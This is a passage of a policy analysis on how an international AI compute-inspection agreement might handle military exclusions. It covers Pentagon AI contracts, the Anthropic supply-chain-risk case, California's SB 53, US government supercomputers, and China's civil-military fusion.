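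The instruction's preference for managed access should favor a narrower exclusion, but its default of excluding a facility when information is missing would favor a broader one. Large cloud operators constantly move work between data halls, and an officer who could not find out in time which halls had handled military data would have to exclude all of them.

#### Firms

Officials would have to stretch the instruction's wording to withhold all 400,000 chips. The instruction does not exclude companies as such, and even its glossary, the broadest part, covers only places. Officials would therefore have to argue that the Pentagon funds or uses each of the four sites.

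The contracts make that argument possible. If the firm answered questions from GenAI.mil at whichever of the four sites had spare chips, the Pentagon would be using all four, even though none of the questions was classified. The July 2025 contracts also pay for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If that refinement fed into the firm's main model, an official could say that the Pentagon had funded work at every site where the firm trained that model. Both arguments rely on a small amount of military business to define a whole building, but the glossary sets no minimum.

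The firm reading would extend well beyond AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent computing to other companies, so a developer with no defense work could escape inspection because its cloud provider had some. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips inspectors would count, is also on the May list. If its sales records became protected information, inspectors would lose one of their best ways to check what every other firm declared.

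### Why a government might not claim the whole firm

The firm itself might object, because exclusion from inspection would make it harder to prove that it obeyed the agreement. Foreign customers and governments may want that proof before they rely on its models, and an agreement could make inspection a condition for buying chips. At 2025 prices, 400,000 H100s cost about $12.5 billion, while the July 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each. Few companies would want a business of that size treated as a military installation for the sake of one contract, particularly after other countries' declared nuclear sites were bombed. Some employees would probably object too. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United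 States Department of War*.

Reciprocity is a stronger restraint. If one defense contract closed all of an American firm's data centers to inspectors, a sale to the Chinese army could do the same for a Chinese firm, and Washington would lose access to the sites it most wanted to see. Other governments copied the American limits on chemical inspections after Congress enacted them, so negotiators could reasonably expect the same here. But reciprocity only restrains a government that cares about inspecting the other side. One that signed mainly for diplomatic reasons might accept the loss.

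The Pentagon's broad definition removes most of the limit that the word "direct" would otherwise place on the exclusion. In ordinary English, a hall that trains a commercial chatbot has at most an indirect connection to a military job at another site. The word would protect inspectors' access much better if an AI agreement defined it and let someone other than the inspected state decide disputes.

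### Why it might

Security officials could reasonably argue for the widest reading. The military runs copies of a model that the firm trained elsewhere, and inspectors who examined the original's training data and code might find weaknesses that would help an enemy mislead the copies. Closing off only the 5,000 chips would not prevent this. Nor would it protect the mission briefings and test data that firms may receive under their contracts, or the knowledge of cleared engineers who return from a combatant command to an ordinary office.

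The objection is that inspectors don't need to read the model to check a training limit. Under the third view, they would compare hashes and rerun samples in a sealed room. These methods are still early, and until they work, an official could argue that the only options are to expose a military model or close the site to inspectors.

A firm might also come to like the exclusion, despite its drawbacks, because it would keep foreign inspectors away from the firm's trade secrets. A developer that wanted to hide a training run could bid low for a small defense contract to get this protection, which the Pentagon could grant at no extra cost. If the exclusion covered whole firms, even a very small contract would shield all of the developer's work.

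According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government, in its dispute with Anthropic, banned all defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The ban was a rule about buying, and the court ruled against it, but it shows that officials who worry about one use of a firm's technology will sometimes apply a rule to the whole firm.

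The site reading seems the most likely result if an agreement left the matter open. Officials would only have to claim that inspectors at one campus might see something classified, not that a whole company was military. That claim would also be hard for outsiders to refute, because the evidence would be the layout of a building they could not enter. In the example, the site reading exempts 20 times as many chips from inspection as the military uses.

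### Anthropic's contracts as a test case

A rule that depends on contracts also changes whenever the contracts do. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic refused the new terms on February 26 because it wanted to keep its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The next day Hegseth publicly directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier from defense contracts.

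The last column below shows a hypothetical case in which an AI agreement was in force throughout and excluded sites that the Pentagon currently funds or uses.

| Date | What happened | Would Anthropic's sites have been excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Pentagon begins using Claude | Yes, as sites it uses |
| July 2025 | Anthropic wins its own contract | Yes, as sites it funds and uses |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a risk, cancels its contracts and orders Claude removed within 180 days | No longer as funded sites, but still as used ones |
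| September 10 | About 10% of classified work is still to be moved | Yes, for as long as the last of it runs |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court upholds the designation | Only until the last use ends |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case | Possibly again, if it wins and the Pentagon buys from it |

Anthropic's status would have depended on a disagreement about surveillance and weapons, which has nothing to do with the size of its training runs. Its data centers did not become more or less dangerous on any of those dates. It is also unclear how much the Pentagon was using Anthropic's models. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban.

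The Pentagon's actual wording would avoid some of this back and forth, but with a worse result, because it covers former defense sites as well as current ones. Anthropic's sites would stay excluded after its last contract ended. New contracts would add sites and expired contracts would not remove any, so the area closed to inspectors could only grow. The May list added five companies to the three that remained from the July 2025 awards. One of the five, Reflection, had not yet released a model to the public, according to Warren.

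#### What the appeals ruling adds

An appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court relied on a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Its ruling concerned procurement, and nobody in the case raised inspections. In late August, a federal judge in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, calling the government's record "slim".

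The appeals ruling gives the defense secretary wide discretion to decide which firms work for the military. If defense contracts shielded firms from foreign inspectors, a secretary could protect a cooperative developer from inspection and expose an uncooperative one. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, an industry group that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, made a related point in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain.

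American courts would probably also be reluctant to question a broad exclusion. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. A developer that wanted its sites opened to inspectors would face a similar argument.

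The ruling may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed decisions favoring the executive branch. The case was still open in November.

#### Contracts that outsiders cannot read

An inspector applying a contract test would also need to know what the contracts contain, and even people with a legal right to the documents have struggled to find out. The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely turns down a military request. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the language. A government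 lawyer first confirmed it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later and asked for more time to investigate.

If the government's own lawyer could not immediately say which text was in force, a foreign inspectorate would have little chance of finding out. It would have to accept the inspected state's word about which firms had contracts and which sites those contracts covered.

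A better rule would exclude only chips inside computing environments approved for classified data and leave all others open to inspection. The Pentagon already approves particular environments for each security level. The rule would exclude the 5,000 chips in the example but not the chips that serve GenAI.mil, and a firm's protection would not depend on its relations with the defense secretary. The government would still control the approvals and could approve a much larger hall than it needed, so the rule would work best with a cap on the total number of excluded chips.

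### California's clause on federal contracts

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, already addresses conflicts between AI safety rules and defense contracts. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law does not provide for inspections, but it requires these developers to publish reports on new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

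Section 5(d), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), exempts a frontier developer from the law only where obeying it would "strictly" conflict with the developer's contract with a federal body. The clause is much narrower than the Pentagon's wording. If a contract forbade a firm to reveal that it had built a certain model for the Navy, the firm would not have to publish a report on that model, but it would still have to meet every requirement that did not conflict with the contract, including publishing reports on its commercial models.

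The contract must also be between the federal body and the developer itself. Claude's use through Palantir's Maven would probably not have counted, because the military's agreement for Maven was with Palantir. That arrangement could have counted under the Pentagon's glossary, which requires only that the military use a place.

A treaty clause modeled on Section 5(d) would exempt at most the 5,000 chips from inspection, and inspectors might still be able to count them if the contract did not forbid it. But the two parties that benefit from the exception also write the contract. An agency and a developer could agree to bar foreigners from all of the firm's buildings, which would create a strict conflict at all four sites. California has some protection against abuse, because its attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law and a court might ask to see the contract. An international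 inspectorate would have no such power unless the treaty provided it. Negotiators could close the gap by recognizing only contract terms that protect classified information, or by ignoring terms signed after the treaty took effect.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess the dangers of a lawful military operation. A developer may redact its published documents to protect national security, but it must keep the full versions for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what kind of material it removed and why. These rules are stricter than the US nuclear exclusion, which requires no explanation to the IAEA.

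New York Governor Kathy Hochul has since signed the final amendment to the state's RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's. This similarity alone does not show that New York adopted California's contract clause. If it did not, a developer with a secret federal contract could owe New York a report that California would excuse.

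## Should government supercomputers be declared?

An AI agreement that excluded only computing environments approved for classified data would exempt some government-owned computers as well as contractors' server halls. The best-known government computers belong to the Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons and also do much of the country's unclassified science. The laboratories' newest machines use the same kinds of chips as commercial AI data centers.

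### The machines

After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories began using computer simulation to check that aging warheads would still work. The largest machine built for that purpose is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It has more than 44,000 AMD processors, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings*. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that El Capitan came second in the November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The American machines Frontier and Aurora came third and fourth.

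Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is much smaller, but it has run a commercial AI model on classified work. Researchers used it for a year on unclassified subjects such as materials and disease, and the laboratory then moved it to a classified network, as planned (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). By August 2025 it was running OpenAI's o3 model there. Los Alamos shares Venado with the other two weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, for work that includes studying how plutonium ages.

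The department's other large machines do open science.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main work | Chips | Rough H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Classified weapons simulation | 44,000 AMD | 44,000 | 26 days |
| Venado | Los Alamos | Classified research since 2025 | 2,560 Nvidia | 2,600 | 15 months |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | Open science | 64,000 Intel | 50,000 | 23 days |
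| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Open science | 38,000 AMD | 15,000 | 77 days |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AI for science | 4,000 AMD | 10,000 | 116 days |
| Perlmutter | Berkeley, California | Open science | 7,000 Nvidia | 2,300 | 17 months |

The H100-equivalents are estimates based on the chips' top speeds in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The times come from the same formula used for withheld military chips. They are optimistic because most of these machines were designed for simulation rather than training.

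More machines are coming under the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration program to combine the national laboratories' computers, AI and research into one platform. Lux was the first large addition, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects a second machine, Discovery, in 2028. Los Alamos will get two, Mission for classified work and Vision for open research. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

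The biggest plan is at Argonne. In July 2026 the laboratory asked companies how they might help build a center with 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) on its grounds, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026). Nvidia has agreed to supply chips, and Argonne expects private investors to contribute at least $6 billion over the first 18 months.

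### How much of the national total they are

The six machines in the table together have about 124,000 H100-equivalents. A single private site, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, had about 760,000 by late May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. By November, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses had become the largest AI data center, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, draws about 42 megawatts, according to TOP500.

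Governments used to hold a larger share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share, in a dataset of known AI supercomputers, rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year and private ones 2.7-fold. The remaining fifth includes universities and every government, so the American laboratories hold much less than that. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts chipmakers' total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the six machines amount to about 0.6% of that. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies then owned about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 71% of the world's AI compute.

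Leaving the government laboratories out would barely change a count of American AI chips. The omission would be smaller than the count's likely error, since researchers cannot yet trace the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips or more. But the danger of a secret training run depends on how many chips go unchecked, and El Capitan alone has almost 14 times the 3,200 that a cap based on 10²⁶ operations would allow.

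The share could also grow. If Argonne's 100,000 GPUs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the new center would have twice the capacity of all six existing machines. Newer chips would give it even more capacity.

### Three kinds of machine that are hard to classify

#### Machines that change networks

Under a rule that excludes only classified computing, Venado would have been open to inspectors in its first year and closed in its second, with the same 2,560 chips. A state could move a machine to a classified network to escape a visit. Inspectors could count the chips before the move, but they could never count those in a new machine that went straight onto a classified network.

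El Capitan has an unclassified sister machine, Tuolumne. Livermore tested one rack from each, along with one from a third machine, and all three had identical parts and reached the same speed, according to Newswise (2024). Inspectors could estimate El Capitan's speed without access to the classified machine by measuring the speed of one Tuolumne rack and multiplying by the number of racks in El Capitan. They would still have to trust the reported number of racks.

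#### Weapons simulation on AI chips

The chips that simulate aging warheads can also train AI models. The two jobs differ mostly in their arithmetic. Simulations need 64-bit numbers to keep small errors from building up, while AI training works with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which a chip can process much faster. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives the top speed of its Lux supercomputer as 317 petaflops for simulation and 20,000 for training, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second.

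The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to which ones matter for AI. LineShine leads the list but has no specialized AI chips, and it came fourth on a test with lower-precision numbers. Lux ranks 14th, but Epoch's data include about 20 private sites with at least ten times its AI capacity. A treaty that required states to declare the top machines in the ranking would include some that can hardly train a large model and miss most of those that can. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting chips, and with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents it would include every machine in the table.

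An AI treaty that counted chips would cover weapons designers because of the hardware they bought. Scher and Thiergart suggest using slow links to keep chips from training together, but this would not help the designers, because large simulations also need fast links. A power sensor like the one Kimpson tested might distinguish simulation from training, but inspectors would first have to record what normal work looks like, which at Livermore would mean recording weapons simulations.

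A job can also combine simulation with AI training. Researchers with time on both Oak Ridge machines can run a simulation on Frontier and train an AI model on the results with Lux. A treaty would have to specify whether the simulation counts as AI work.

#### Private data centers on government land

The Argonne center would be privately funded, sit on federal land and have a national laboratory among its users. Whether it counted as a government machine would depend on which of these criteria the treaty used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because many customers work remotely.

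Other private projects would be built on more sensitive government sites. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force invited companies to lease land for data centers at five bases. A developer could train an ordinary commercial model at any of these places.

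If an AI agreement borrowed the Pentagon's nuclear definitions, officials could try to exclude a government supercomputer because of the land it stands on or the defense work nearby. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for instance, is near a plant that makes uranium parts for warheads. US law forbids the government to declare sensitive Energy Department sites to the IAEA, and Congress could pass a similar ban for AI.

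A private data center on government land could still be open to inspection. IAEA inspectors already check surplus plutonium at Savannah River, where weapons work also takes place, because the government sets apart one building for them. A commercial data center with its own fence and entrance could work the same way. The simplest treaty rule would ignore who owns the land and treat a private data center there like any other, which would also stop developers from leasing space on a base to avoid inspectors.

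Government machines can have private customers as well. Half of Lux's computing time goes to the Genesis Mission. AMD, which helped to pay for the machine, uses some of the other half and can sell time to outside partners, public or private. The smallest purchase, 175,000 node-hours over six months, is enough to run 3,200 chips for 18 days. By the formula above, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 12 times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Over a year, the whole half that does not go to the Genesis Mission would be enough for one run of 10²⁶ operations. If a treaty exempted all government supercomputers, a company could rent time on one to train a model that inspectors would have stopped elsewhere.

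### What a declaration could contain

Negotiators have at least four options for a machine like El Capitan.

| Option | What the United States would file | What a rival would learn that is not already public | What it still could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the machine | Nothing | Nothing | Whether there are other machines it has never heard of |
| Existence and size | Location, type and number of chips | Almost nothing | What the chips do |
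| Add the share of AI use | The same, plus the percentage of hours spent on AI | How much weapons designers rely on AI | Whether the percentage is true |
| Open it to checks | The same, plus records or samples of jobs | At least when the machine is busy | Little, if the checks work |

The second option would reveal very little new information about the machines the United States has announced. Los Alamos published Venado's chip count, the name of the OpenAI model and several of its uses months after moving the machine to a classified network. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gives El Capitan's maker, location and speed. Procurement records can reveal a machine even earlier. Argonne posted its request on SAM.gov, the federal contracting website, so anyone could read the planned number of chips, the location and the supplier before construction began. Less is public about newer classified systems.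 The department's announcement of Mission gives the builder, the chip family and the dates, but not the number of chips.

The share of a supercomputer's time spent on AI reveals little about the size of its training runs. El Capitan's chips supply about 385 million chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million. A government could truthfully report that 10% of the machine's time went to AI and have used that time for a run of this size. Only a share below about 7% would rule that out. The size of the largest training run would be better to report, because the treaty limits that size and disclosing it would reveal less about the laboratory's daily work.

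Checks would be easiest on the open-science machines. Oak Ridge sells Lux's time by the node-hour, so it must already keep the kind of job register that compute accounting needs. But Lux and Frontier also have security controls that let users work with export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans to support work on Lux that falls under the stricter rules on arms exports. Foreign inspectors could read the register but might not be allowed to examine some of the jobs listed in it. On El Capitan and Venado, inspectors would depend on methods for checking secret work that researchers are still developing.

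### Could rivals infer weapons work?

The argument for leaving government supercomputers off a register is that adversaries could use it to infer things about nuclear weapons. A sudden order for more chips might suggest a new warhead, and a burst of activity on El Capitan might suggest that designers had found a fault in an old one. This is a fair worry about the third and fourth options, but a weak objection to declaring El Capitan's chip count, which the laboratory has already given to reporters.

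Security officials could answer that the laboratories now choose what to publish and when, and that a treaty would take away that choice. A register updated every 90 days, as MIRI proposes, would show each expansion soon after it happened. Officials could also argue that the existence of an intelligence agency's supercomputer may itself be secret, so even the smallest declaration would reveal something. Public sources would probably miss such a machine. Epoch's tracker generally includes sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, and a machine like El Capitan needs about a third of that.

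This is the strongest argument for omission, but it applies only to secret machines, not to publicly known ones such as El Capitan and Venado. Governments could declare the secret machines' compute as a single total, subject to a cap, without naming agencies or places.

The case for declaring government supercomputers begins with their computing power. El Capitan could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under a month. Venado is too small for that, but it could fine-tune an existing model, and its classified network has already hosted an OpenAI model. Venado's chips could reach MIRI's limit for fine-tuning, 10²³ operations, in about 11 hours. The laboratories also have cleared staff and guarded buildings, which a government would need for a secret AI project.

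If inspectors watched every large commercial site while government laboratories stayed off the register, the laboratories would become a much better place to hide a frontier model than they are now. Supporters of leaving them off can reply that a government wanting the most powerful secret model would do better to take over part of a commercial site such as Prometheus, which could do 10²⁶ operations in a day and a half. The weapons designers who wait for time on El Capitan would also notice if it were unavailable for a month. But a project could spread the same work over a year and use only 7% of the machine's time, which colleagues might attribute to maintenance or another team's research.

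Washington also has a selfish reason to prefer declarations. It already publishes most of what the second option would require, while China publishes less each year. According to TOP500, the number of Chinese machines in its ranking fell from 63 to 46 in the first half of 2025 and to 18 by November 2026, when there were 163 American ones. Operators enter the ranking voluntarily, so the decline does not mean China has fewer supercomputers. LineShine ranked first when it joined the list in June 2026. If both countries had to register their government machines, and did so honestly, the United States would probably learn more than it disclosed.

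## How much could China withhold under civil-military fusion?

*Civil-military fusion* (usually called military-civil fusion in American documents) is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and infrastructure. Because the government has spent years trying to remove the separation, a government laboratory may be harder to distinguish from a private developer with a defense contract in China than in the United States. If an AI agreement let each state exclude its military work, Beijing could in theory cite this policy to close almost any laboratory, cloud company or data center to inspectors.

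### What the policy aimed at, and what became of it

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and officials under him studied how other countries, including the United States, combined civilian and military industry. Under Xi Jinping, the main aim has been to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on civilian technology and to make state-owned arms makers compete with newer firms.

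Xi set up a Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission in 2017 to push the policy through, but other bodies do much of the daily work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees seven universities with close military ties, and SASTIND, a state agency for defense science and industry, regulates military production. Local governments have created industrial parks for firms that serve both military and civilian markets.

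The term then faded from public documents. Ho reports in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* that it had appeared in the government's annual work report since 2014 but was missing in 2020. It was also missing from the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told The Wire China (2024) that Washington had talked about fusion so much that "we made it radioactive".

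The aims of civil-military fusion continued after the term fell out of use. Janes, a defense publisher, reported that the Communist Party's statement on that plan called for an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". *China Pursues ‘National Strategic Integration’ for its Centenary Goals*, from the Indian institute MP-IDSA, describes this as fusion's successor. According to Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, the plan for 2026 to 2030, which Beijing released in March 2026, promises better "green channels" to speed advanced civilian technology into military use.

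Tang takes the repeated promises as a sign that earlier reforms disappointed. The army's newspaper warned in 2019 that the policy had slowed or stalled in some regions, and obstacles still keep civilian firms out of the defense supply chain. So the policy documents show what Beijing wants but are a poor guide to how many AI firms do military work. Officials might also hesitate to cite fusion as grounds for excluding a company from inspection, because that would confirm what Washington alleges about Chinese firms, many of which sell abroad.

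### China's record with inspectors

Like the United States, China voluntarily offered to open some of its civilian nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. Under the IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988 Between the People's Republic of China*, in force since 1989, China lists the facilities it is willing to open and the agency chooses among them. The agency has applied safeguards at only a few, including a Russian-supplied uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province.

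China's Additional Protocol took effect in March 2002, seven years before the American one. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) describes China as the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the domestic procedures. But China had much less to carry out, because its protocol mostly concerns nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states. Most domestic activity falls outside the protocol, so China has little need for a clause like Article 1.b.

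On its page, the ministry also supports stronger safeguards and wider use of comprehensive agreements and Additional Protocols. Comprehensive agreements are for states without nuclear weapons, so wider use of them would place no new obligations on China. China used to voluntarily report its stock of civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year, but stopped after the figures for 2016.

China accepted more scrutiny under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in April 1997. It declared former production facilities and has hosted routine inspections of its large chemical industry ever since. It also has its own reason to want inspectors, because they check the destruction of chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. The State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on toxins and on drugs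 that could be used as weapons.

An earlier search may help explain Chinese wariness. In 1993, before the convention took effect, the United States accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapon ingredients to Iran. After weeks of dispute, a Saudi team with American advisers searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none.

In negotiations over the nuclear test ban treaty, Chinese diplomats opposed letting one country's spy satellites trigger an inspection, and wanted inspections to require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council. The final text requires 30 of 51 votes and lets states cite their own intelligence. China's 2021 position paper on military AI asks states not to seek absolute military advantage, but proposes no inspections to check whether they comply.

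China has opened more to inspection under treaties that set the same rules for every member than under agreements where it could write its own terms. That is normal for a nuclear power, but it suggests that China would offer only limited access under an AI agreement that let each state define its own exclusion.

### How mixed are civilian and military AI?

#### What the army buys

The best public evidence is the PLA's purchasing. McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organizations, and the researchers looked up the ownership of the 338 that had won at least two.

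| Type of supplier | Organizations | Average contract | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | $170,000 | $100.8 million |
| State-owned companies and their institutes | 40 | $747,000 | $242.9 million |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $161,000 | $43.4 million |

Most of the suppliers were firms with no declared state owner, and two-thirds of these were founded after 2010. But the state-owned companies got most of the money, and 11 of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. Only one of the newer firms, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It works on speech and translation and has close ties to the better-known AI company iFlytek. Tsinghua University won seven contracts, including one for software that generates fake targets for drones.

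These sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. At 2025 prices, the average contract of a firm without state ownership would buy about five H100s. All the awards with a published value total $535.5 million, which would buy about 17,000 H100s, but the army spent much of it on drones, simulators and data systems. A single Pentagon contract with an AI developer in July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million.

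The comparison makes China look better than it should, because the dataset contains no classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues say that the dataset almost certainly understates what the army buys and that some firms hide their ties to the state. A set of awards from early 2023 is also missing, so the data do not measure growth well.

Other studies suggest the same. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published McFaul and colleagues' report, had earlier examined 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. In a newer study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, researchers read thousands of the PLA's requests. Many were for quick, cheap trials, and the government offered subsidies and tax breaks to civilian firms that adapted their products. None of these arrangements would require a company to hand over a data center.

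The Chinese army can also use a commercial model without buying anything. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had adapted a version of Llama to process military intelligence. Meta, an American company, had released the model for anyone to download, as Alibaba and DeepSeek do with many of theirs. If an exclusion covered any firm whose products the military uses, a download might be enough for a firm to qualify. China could then claim the exclusion for DeepSeek, but the same rule would absurdly make Meta a supplier to the Chinese army.

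#### Laboratories and supercomputers

State computing centers are better candidates for exclusion than most companies. Hanso (2025), writing for ICDS, an Estonian think tank, reports that in 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers. Some of the national centers mix military and civilian work by design. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology developed Tianhe-2, for years the world's fastest supercomputer, which was housed at a center in Guangzhou that served universities and companies. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to four other centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, saying they supported military modernization.

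The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research body, won 92 of the contracts McFaul and colleagues found, worth $19.8 million. Its institutes also do ordinary science. An inspectorate would face the same problem there as with the American machines that change networks or sell time to companies, but Chinese centers publish less about who uses them.

#### The Pentagon's list

Since 2021 the Pentagon has published a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The June 2026 list named 188 companies and was the first lasting version to give a reason for each (DLA Piper, *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US*, 2026). The table shows the reasons for some large AI and computing firms, taken from the US Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

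| Firm | Main business in AI | Ties that the Pentagon cited |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cloud and models | The industry ministry; indirectly, the agency that holds the state's company shares |
| Baidu | Models and search | The same |
| SenseTime | Image recognition and models | The same |
| Tencent | Cloud and models | Indirectly, the PLA |
| Huawei | Chips and data centers | The industry ministry; indirectly, the shareholding agency |
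| Sugon | Supercomputers | Indirectly, the industry ministry, the shareholding agency and the PLA |

The notice mentions no military contract for any of them. A firm can count as a fusion "contributor" through affiliation with the industry ministry, an official award for promising small companies, or an address in a fusion zone. Neither DeepSeek nor iFlytek Digital, the newer firm with the most army contracts in McFaul and colleagues' data, is on the list. Their absence may mean only that the Pentagon found no American operations, which the law requires for a listing. Still, the list is a much better measure of closeness to the Chinese state than of military work.

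### Could Beijing call any AI firm military?

Many in Washington already see China's large technology companies as part of the fusion program. FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) describes the Pentagon's list as naming companies that support the program, with Alibaba and Baidu as prominent examples. In December 2025 the House China Select Committee (2025) asked the Pentagon to add more firms, including makers of large AI models, and called them "central to PLA modernization".

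Chinese law gives this view some support. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on mobilization lets the government requisition civilian property for defense. A company that wanted to admit inspectors to its data centers could hardly refuse an order to close them. On this reading, China could withhold any site it liked, and inspectors could learn nothing from that decision about what the military did there.

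Evidence from contracts supports a more modest picture, in which private firms sell the army many small things and state-owned companies still get the larger deals. Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label (Liu 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). Alibaba sued the Pentagon on June 23 to challenge its designation (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*). A judge has since told the Pentagon not to apply a related lobbying restriction to Alibaba for now (Fortune 2026).

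Chinese officials have long answered complaints about fusion by saying that every major power combines military and civilian industry, citing large American companies as examples. That argument has become easier to make. Eight American companies have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, private developers are to build data centers on land where the Energy Department does weapons work, and in 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels, including one each from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. If Beijing applied the Pentagon's own tests to American firms, it would find government grants, official programs and federal sites. It would also find classified work, which the Pentagon's notice does not attribute to Alibaba.

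Analysts who spoke to The Wire China said China's one-party system sets it apart from other countries that use private industry for defense. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same to the PLA. Even if American firms are freer to refuse, an exclusion would depend on what the government claims about them. An American official who wanted to call Google a military firm would have more published evidence than a Chinese official would have for Baidu.

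### Applying the broadest rule to both countries

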